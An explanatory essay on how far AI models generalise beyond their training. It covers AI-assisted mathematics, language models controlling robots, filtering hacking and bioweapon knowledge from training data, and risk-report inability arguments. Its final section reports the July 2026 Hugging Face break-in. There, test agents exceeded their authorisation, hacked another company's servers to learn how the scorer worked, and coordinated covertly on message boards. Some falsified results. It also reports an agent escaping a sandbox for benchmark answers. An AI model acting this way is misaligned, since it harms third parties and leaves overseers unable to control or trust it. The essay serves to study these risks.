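Memories from one kind of work can also make an agent worse at another. *XferAgent* (2026) reports that one model did worse on a set of general questions with each competing memory method than with no memory method. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a November 2026 paper from Apple, agents carried memories between four environments. Memories from each of the other three environments helped agents fix more software bugs but made them less successful at errands in simulated everyday apps.

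## Unsolved mathematics and robot control: much training data and little

Whoever writes a puzzle or a game knows its solution, and copies of that solution may reach a model's training data. An open mathematical problem is new in a stronger sense, because there is no known answer for a model to remember. But a language model's pretraining includes a great many papers and textbooks on the surrounding subject, and its developers can train it further on proofs that a computer marks as right or wrong.

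Robot control is new to a model for almost the opposite reason. Nearly any adult can put a plate in a dishwasher, but people rarely write down how far each finger bends, so a model trained mostly on text has had little chance to learn it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude.

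Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified it the next day. The checks show that the proof is correct but don't explain it.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described the collaboration. Alpöge chose the direction, combining two quite different ideas that already appeared in a simplified problem, and found the right setting for using them on the real one. After that, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", making tens of contributions that Alpöge found astonishing.

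In the letter's one example, the proof derives from a method Stepanov used on an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The method limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for 100 of them, there are at most 10 solutions.

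Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeats. The simplified problem led Alpöge and Claude to consider a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would stand in for one repeat. Claude suggested that a sum of length X needed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for a sum of length one million.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because it needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The letter supports the point about guidance. It is harder to tell whether Claude could have found the proof without it, and testing this would require having the same model attempt the problem by itself. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude, and the Lean checks verify the proof but not the account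 of who contributed what.

OpenAI's models had much less help with the results the company released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, roughly one in eleven. The company described 63 per cent of these as full solutions and 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Almost all came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and they took an average of about three hours of computing each. These results are better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without an expert steering it.

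### Thirty-two problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had a solution. The count for the six months to early December 2026 was 32, more than for the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Some of the 32 solutions came from AI alone and others from people who relied heavily on it. Ranking problems by mentions favours famous ones, which are not necessarily the furthest from known methods. The count is strong evidence that AI has made mathematics much faster, but it doesn't measure how far each solution went beyond what the model had learned.

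djbinder's figures on counterexamples are more relevant to that. A single counterexample refutes a general statement, and a computer can sometimes find one by trying huge numbers of cases. A proof has to cover every case, which usually takes an argument. If AI were mainly a fast searcher, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for OpenAI's release is similar, at 78 out of 372, or 21 per cent. The comparison is rough, because some counterexamples require a lot of theory, but it gives no support to the idea that AI succeeds mainly by trying cases.

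### Old methods in new combinations

A proof can be new even if it uses only known methods. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in a March 2026 interview that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Tao's standard is useful because he set it before anyone knew what the proof looked like.

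Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said that the proof basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. It may also contain a new type of mathematics, but few people can judge. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

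OpenAI's October proofs also rely on existing methods. One ruled out part of the region where an exception to the Riemann hypothesis could have existed. Leech and colleagues rate its originality as perhaps "nothing much", because the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Another proof concerns whether any algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, and the model's proof does not need such a definition. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects mathematicians to find many uses for them.

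Human mathematicians work in much the same way. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. Sauer's own trick is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

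Like Sauer before it, the model found an unexpected use for a known technique. If that counts as staying within one's training, Sauer did so too. Finding such uses is also hard. Most students who had just read the fortress story failed to see that its solution applied to the radiation problem, and the network that Gangloff and Hůla trained on number puzzles did much worse when it had to combine two rules it had never seen together.

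Models know something about every field, which gives them one large advantage over mathematicians. A number theorist may never have heard of a trick from ergodic theory, so a model might solve more problems without making bigger leaps. To distinguish broader knowledge from bigger leaps, researchers could train a model only on mathematics published before a major discovery and see whether it finds the key idea.

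### Language models in a robot's body

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November 2026 test on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and programs. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details such as the melody to play.

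GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. In every navigation episode, the models walked the robot to the goal without moving a package. But in 90 dishwasher episodes, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

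Once a model knows where the piano keys are, it can write a program that presses them in order. A controller handling a plate or a shirt has to keep adjusting, because the plate can slip and the shirt changes shape when touched. If this difference explains the pattern, the models succeeded largely by applying their programming skills, which they have trained on extensively.

Artificial Analysis compares the models only with each other, so the test has no human baseline. A fair baseline would come from people who controlled the same simulated robot through its camera, after the same five practice episodes. People loading a real dishwasher would not be a fair comparison, because they would be using bodies they have had all their lives. People can certainly learn to operate robots, since recordings of human operators are the main training data for robot models, but they might not be able to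 load the dishwasher after only five practice episodes.

Results on real robots also improved quickly in 2026. In a test by the company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model in this test to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

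Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, so most of these tasks still lack a reliable controller.

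### Robot models in unfamiliar homes

Robot control models also have trouble with unfamiliar conditions. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a spoken or written command into movements. It had learned each basic task from recordings of robots, but the test added something missing from those recordings. The researchers then trained a second version, adding a few hours of video that showed people doing the task under the new conditions.

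| Task | What the robot recordings lacked | Robot recordings only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | This home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first column of results measures how well π0.5 performed on something really new to it. It had tidied spice racks in other homes, but it succeeded less than a third of the time in this one. Without the video, it put the eggs into cartons at random, so its score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that it had partly learned to sort them.

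The second column shows something different, because the camera operators filmed in the same home where the robot later worked. The model had therefore trained on video of that home, although the robot had never worked there. Learning from another body is still a form of transfer, and Kareer and colleagues found that it appeared only when the model had first trained on a wide enough variety of places, tasks and robots. They did not test people, who would probably not need three hours of video before tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home.

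### Does AI reasoning depend on knowledge and exact feedback?

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation proposed a general explanation of where AI does well. According to its report *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in any field that meets two conditions:

- the underlying model already knows enough about the field;
- the field provides an exact check of whether an answer is correct.

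The foundation concludes that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the field and that human reasoning does not.

Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs of October and November are what the foundation's claim predicts. They also suggest that a model doesn't need an exact check for every result, since only 42 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't determine whether a valid one, such as a chain of √X theta lifts, is worth taking. Exact feedback may matter more while a model is learning to reason than when it later tackles a hard problem.

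The foundation's own games are harder to reconcile with the first condition. Their designers removed whatever a model might have read about, but the best scores still rose from under 1 per cent to almost 100 within six months. The models may have known enough about games in general, but if such broad knowledge counts, the condition rules out very little. The games do meet the second condition, because a player can see when a level is complete.

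The robot results fit the claim better. Models failed at laundry, which text describes poorly, and succeeded at tasks they could turn into programs. Laundry may also be harder for mechanical hands, whatever the model knows, but Kareer and colleagues' experiment partly separates these explanations. Training on human video added to the model's knowledge without changing the robot's hands, and success at the two household tasks roughly doubled. A lack of knowledge was therefore a large part of the problem, at least for that model.

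The foundation cites no experiment for its claim that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field, and people struggled with Dubey and colleagues' redrawn video game, which is evidence against the claim. Alpöge could guide Claude only because of long experience in number theory. People are good with unfamiliar dishwashers because they have handled dishes since childhood. People and models may differ more in what they know than in how much their reasoning depends on knowledge.

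### Jeremy Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, who in 2018 helped develop the training approach that today's language models are based on, argued in a March 2026 podcast that these models do badly outside the range of their training data. He uses them every day, and they type about 90 per cent of his new code. He accepts that they can creatively combine what they have seen, and that the number of possible combinations is vast. But he compares them to a curve drawn through points on a graph, which is reliable between the points but can be wildly wrong beyond them. In his own research, he often sees a model go from being brilliant to missing the most basic facts.

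Howard's best example is a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote without access to the code of any existing one. Howard points out that LLVM, a widely used compiler system, appears many times in the training data. Claude's version also repeats a design decision that LLVM's creator now regards as a mistake and that no other compiler shares. This is strong evidence that Claude drew on LLVM, but one case of borrowing doesn't show that models can only borrow.

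Howard, citing mathematicians, also said that AI solved open problems only by combining closely related results. That may have been true in March, but it doesn't fit the October proofs, which used Sauer's trick to solve two problems from very different areas.

Some of Howard's critics reply that "outside the training data" has no clear meaning if the inside includes everything one could assemble from all human writing. Howard's claim, like the similar claim about people, has to predict failures, and it predicted that models would do badly at things like unfamiliar games and robot bodies. The game scores now count heavily against that prediction, while the robot scores are mixed.

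Other critics blame a lack of information. A model starts without knowing what the user wants or has already tried, and one programmer found that Claude could match or surpass him once he had explained all this in detail. When he left Claude to work this out alone, it usually went wrong. Later models improved at this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules and goals of ARC-AGI-3's games unaided, though there is far less to find out in a small game than in a research project.

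A further reply is that people don't go far beyond what they know in one step either. Most hard problems need several ideas, and once nearly all of them are public, separate groups often find the solution at about the same time. On this view, people extend their knowledge in small steps over months, and the models of early 2026 could not keep learning for that long. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof covers 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the final result on 16 November. By then, a model could contribute to a project of that length, though with a mathematician guiding it.

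Howard's comparison with a curve also leaves out that a model, unlike a curve, can test its guesses. In Lean or in a game, it can drop a guess that fails and build on one that works. But Howard's main complaint was about designing software unlike anything that already exists. He finds that models offer designs that resemble known ones and are often disastrous for the purpose at hand. No quick test can identify a good design for such software, so the successes in mathematics are weak evidence that models have overcome the problem.

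## Dangerous skills that training left out or did not aim at

Jeremy Howard complained that models lack skills their training did not cover. For dangerous skills, that limit would be welcome. A developer could leave a skill out of training and argue that the model therefore can't cause any harm that requires it. This inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A model that lacks the skill to build a weapon can't help a terrorist build one or build one for its own purposes.

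The argument works only under three conditions:

- The skill was really absent from the training data. Of the four meanings of "no prior training", this is a demanding one, no earlier exposure to the domain. A developer who says that nobody trained a model to do something may mean only that it had no practice on that type of task.
- The model can't assemble the skill from others that its developers did teach it.
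- The model can't pick up the skill after training, whether from a document in its prompt, a web search or further training by someone who has its weights.

The results in mathematics and games give some reason to doubt the last two. OpenAI's model solved open problems by combining known methods from distant fields, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen. But proofs and small games are very different from weapons or break-ins, and better evidence comes from developers who removed dangerous material and measured what their models could still do.

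### Moonshot removes hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with public weights, and the developer can't take it back. Moonshot therefore tried to weaken the model's hacking ability before publishing them. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

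Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did after noticing that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

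The test uses real flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. A model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack in an isolated environment. The table gives odds as successes per failure.

| Model | Tasks solved | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, security data removed | 81.0% | 4.3 |
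| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 |

Antipov (2026) points out in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that scoring 81 per cent on the test doesn't mean the model could break into eight out of ten programs an attacker chose. The test included a hint, which the model wouldn't have elsewhere, and set no strict time limit.

The two versions of K3.1 Pro followed the same recipe apart from the filtering, so the gap of 9.5 points is a reasonable estimate of what the removed material contributed. Developers seldom publish comparisons like this, and outsiders can't make them. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the filtered version still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's gain. That share slightly understates the effect of filtering, because scores near 100 per cent have little room to rise.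 The rest of the training multiplied K3's odds of success by about 8.5, and the security material multiplied them by a further 2.2.

The comparison can't show where the 47.7 points came from. Some security material may have slipped through, especially borderline text such as a discussion of a crash that never mentions an attack. Maier notes that Moonshot published nothing about what was in its training data, so it is impossible to estimate how much did.

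Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The extra training may have made it better at using that knowledge. So filtering the later stages of training can't show what a model would do if it had never read about security.

The remaining explanation, and the most worrying one for the inability argument, is that hacking ability comes from learning ordinary programming. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with reading code and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend. According to Antipov, Moonshot itself thinks that progress in programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions automatically improves hacking ability. This is plausible, but testing it properly would mean filtering out security material from pretraining onwards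 and then teaching the model to program as usual. Nobody has reported doing this with a model of Kimi's size.

Even a modest reduction in a skill can matter to a company's goal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten that score, but the released version did not. The release therefore meets Moonshot's aim of not advancing the frontier, but this is a much weaker claim than saying the model lacks the skill.

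It was fair to say that K3 lacked the skill for cyberattacks, at least compared with the best models. British and American government testers, whose results NIST published, had K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so its main limit was skill. On Moonshot's own test, the next version had overcome most of that limit.

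### Filtering biology before pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a biology version of the experiment that Kimi's developers could not run on an existing model. In *Deep Ignorance*, they filtered the pretraining data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, then trained models from scratch, so the models had no earlier exposure to draw on. They measured this knowledge with a public set of questions that are close to the dangerous subject but harmless in themselves.

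The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which caught 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. One version discarded every flagged document, including a lot of harmless science. Another did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage of training it used a small classifier to screen the flagged documents and kept about half of them. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. A matching model trained on the unfiltered data.

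A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On the original question set, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version of the test that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered the multiple-choice score, but by less than circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model so that its internal processing is scrambled when a forbidden subject comes up. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

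The two methods differed more when the researchers tried to undo them.

| Attempt to recover the knowledge | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the kind of text the filter removed | Largely held | Failed early |
| Further training on Wikipedia text | Held | Failed quickly |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Further training and the passage together | Failed | Failed |

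The Wikipedia result is the most revealing because that text was not about biological threats. A model that recovered its knowledge after training on it must still have had that knowledge in its weights, hidden by circuit breaking. The filtered models recovered nothing, as expected if they had never learned the facts.

The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this much training in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Making the question set and its accompanying documents, which are less dangerous than the real material, reportedly cost more than $200,000.

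The filtered models answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, supplying each abstract along with its question. The models had learned to read and reason about biology in general, and lacked only the particular facts. The test was easy, since anyone could find the answer in the abstract, and a person who already has the right paper doesn't need a model to read it. It therefore doesn't show that a filtered model could carry out a long project using many papers. But it does show that filtering out facts protects only as long as the model can't get them elsewhere, and many current models can search the web.

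### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering brought a biology score down to chance but left a hacking score at 81 per cent, probably largely because of where the necessary information is. A model can't work out by reasoning which mutations turned up in a particular experiment, so it has to have read the result somewhere, but the information needed to find a flaw in a program is in the code itself. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code and a hint, so it was closer to the version of the biology test that supplied the abstract, on which the filtered biology models also did well.

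O'Brien and colleagues offer a related hypothesis for why filtering doesn't work on everything. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails on general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on any particular knowledge. Their paper doesn't discuss reasoning skills such as finding flaws in code, but by the same logic these would be closer to general tendencies, because the ability to follow what a program does comes from millions of documents, and a filter for hacking would catch hardly any of them.

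This is an explanation after the fact, and the two experiments differ in other ways that could account for the result. Kimi has about 400 times as many weights as the biology models. Moonshot tested an agent that could act and try again, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked single questions. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, and Kimi might have scored far below 81 per cent if it had been trained on no security material at all.

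The subjects don't divide neatly into facts and skills either. Hacking often depends on knowing the quirks of a particular system. Making a biological weapon would take planning, laboratory skill and the ability to work out why something went wrong, but O'Brien and colleagues say their questions measure factual knowledge, not these abilities. A chance-level score on those questions is therefore good evidence that a small model doesn't know the facts, but poor evidence about a large reasoning model that can look them up. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online, so it could at least look things up.

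### Hacking ability that nobody aimed for

Developers can only deliberately leave out a skill they anticipate. Anthropic said in 2026 that the hacking ability of its Mythos models had arisen without specific training. That statement describes what the developers were aiming for, not what was in the training data. A model can have no specific training in hacking and still have thousands of bug reports, security fixes and accounts of past attacks in its training data, because these are common on the public internet.

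Moonshot's case shows how far a developer's intentions can differ from what its training rewards. The company's reinforcement learning included security tasks, so the model was rewarded for security work, which counts as training whatever its purpose. Maier's statement that "Nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose" may still be true of the company's intentions.

Anthropic's statement is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous skill can appear with nothing related in the training data. It is much stronger evidence that a list of what a company set out to teach a model doesn't show what the model can't do. This holds whether the skill came from stray security documents or from general programming ability, since the company wasn't trying to teach it in either case. If general programming is the source, filtering it out would probably also make the model worse at writing code, which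 is one of the main things customers pay for, and Moonshot kept those tasks in.

### Inability in risk reports

A company can also use tests of the finished model to argue that it lacks a skill, without relying on what the training data contained. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this in assessing whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. The limitations it lists include that these skills may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. The last matters here because a model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose.

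It is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. One success proves the ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester set the task up badly, as Firestone warned. Tests can also be too easy to reveal a model's limits. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't use them to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

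METR then reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and on training meant to give the models good aims. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

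The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Both organisations thought the risk was low, but their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because the reviewers' main reason weakens as models become more capable. Kimi went from solving a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks to four-fifths in a single upgrade. If something similar happened to the skills that matter in Anthropic's report, the case for low risk would have to rest on the safeguards and the alignment training, which the reviewers trusted less.

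Within weeks there were signs that the margin was getting thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. This time METR had extensive access to private data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

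Whether a model appears unable to do something also depends on the harness, as scores on the ARC tests did. A model that fails a dangerous task on its own might succeed with better software or in a large team. In July 2026, a group of hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

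## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents did and wrote. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

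### From an impossible task to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block such work, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

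Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
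| 26 June–6 July | Agents take control of the service and overload it. OpenAI replaces it, which wipes the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, soon running tens of thousands of agents |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and learn how to work out the flag for any task |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join in |
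| 12 July | The agents gain wider access, but many of them, including the main coordinators, suddenly stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover its role, tell Hugging Face and announce it publicly |

About 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

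### Why the agents joined

The agents had the right answers, called flags, before they attacked Hugging Face. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they assumed an automatic scorer would check how they had found the flags and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in gaining access to systems, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records were the main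 motive for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, but the pattern fits the many messages about the scorer.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. According to both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them tried to do so.

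### What the investigators could not see

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its evidence came from the last week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI removed from their report some details of the model's training that would help show how much of the behaviour the model had practised.

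The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified results. The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering, though the cases they found were small tests.

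A commenter in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, a lot of access for outsiders, but the terms let it remove any non-public information from their report.

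They did not examine the events of 19 July, which OpenAI says were separate from the Hugging Face attack. That day, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. In a separate test run, agents using a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain control of the package service. The newer agents benefited from experience that was in neither their training nor their instructions. Researchers measure this kind of benefit when they give an agent records of earlier tasks, but nobody had intended these records to be available.

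### What the agents had practised

OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also unintentionally gave the model some practice at cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test environment, copied the original and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

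| Part of the incident | What had happened in training | What was new in July |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around obstacles | Agents used unintended tools and sometimes earned reward for it | They broke into another company's servers |
| Cooperating | Agents shared work through an official tool, usually in small groups | Hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together |
| Leaving messages | Agents occasionally improvised ways to communicate, including through the package service | They found another way after OpenAI replaced the service, and used it on a far larger scale |
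| Using exposed logins | An agent used one in May to search Hugging Face for a missing file | Agents used them as a step towards an attack |

The technical report says the message board took the models outside the "typical distribution" of their training. This is true of the board's size and of cooperation between agents with different tasks. But the report also says the main model had trained while an earlier board existed, so the basic idea of leaving messages in the package service was not new to it.

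Some agents reacted to the July board with great excitement, as if they had never imagined such a thing. Their reaction is weak evidence of novelty, because training can strengthen a habit without giving a model any memory of the episodes that produced it.

### Far transfer, recombination or habit?

By Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, most of the transfer was fairly near. The field was still computer security, the purpose was still to pass a test, and the agents still worked by writing commands and reading the results. The social setting changed much more. An agent that had learned to share one task with a few helpers was now exchanging favours with hundreds of agents that had tasks of their own.

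The way the agents organised themselves is therefore the best candidate for far transfer. Two agents independently set up personal inboxes within about five hours of each other, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nobody had asked for this, but inboxes and digital signatures are common in the human world that the models had read about. The agents found new uses for known ideas, much as OpenAI's mathematical model did with Sauer's trick.

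Recombination explains most of the attack itself. Some of these skills had already appeared together in training, like the pairs of rules that Gangloff and Hůla's network handled well. The agent that left a note in May was already improvising a way to get help from other agents with a task it could not complete. The July attack involved more steps, more participants and a different target.

A trained habit of pursuing scores would explain why the agents tried to break in, but it less obviously explains why some risked their own tasks to gather information for others. Many had already concluded that they could not pass, so they had little to lose. One cancelled an experiment because the risk to its own task was too high. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as "generalization from multi-agent training", in which cooperation is useful. Helping other agents may therefore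 have been another trained habit.

These explanations are compatible. The evidence best fits the view that the aim came from trained habits and the means from recombined skills. Far transfer is needed, if at all, only to explain parts of the group's organisation.

The message board also meant that very few agents had to come up with the idea themselves. Every agent that read the board got a hint like the one in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, along with working code. An idea that occurs to only one agent in ten thousand can therefore still be dangerous if the others can read about it. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before an agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face, and the share then rose to over 90 per cent.

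Wijk and colleagues think the group also achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. If so, a developer can't rule out dangerous capabilities in a model by testing agents one at a time.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations into whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour or it emerged suddenly. OpenAI has published a partial answer, finding that complex cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The increase could reflect a stronger tendency to behave this way or greater skill, since a more capable model can find more ways to cheat.

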